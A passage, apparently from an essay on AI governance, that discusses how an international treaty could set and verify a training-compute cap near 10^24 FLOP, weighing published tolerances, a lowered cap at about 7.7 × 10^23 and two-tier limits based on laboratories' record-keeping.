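A published tolerance would also tempt developers to exceed the limit. If the inspector could act only above 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a laboratory with accurate internal records could aim for 1.15 × 10^24 and would probably avoid action. The parties could reduce this temptation by keeping totals within the tolerance illegal and investigating them further. A total between 1 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^24 would then lead to a re-run of part of the training and a closer look at the logs, but not to sanctions.

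Alternatively, the parties could lower the cap to allow for error in the estimates. If they believe that 10^24 operations is the most they can safely allow and the true total may be up to 30% above the estimate, they could set the legal limit for reported totals at about 7.7 × 10^23. This protects the purpose of the treaty better than a tolerance does, but a laboratory with excellent records would lose almost a quarter of its allowance because other laboratories measure badly.

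Two limits would be fairer than one. A laboratory that kept full logs, saved its rollouts and let inspectors re-run random segments could train with up to 10^24 FLOP, while one that could provide only chip-hours and an assumed utilisation would have to stop at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.
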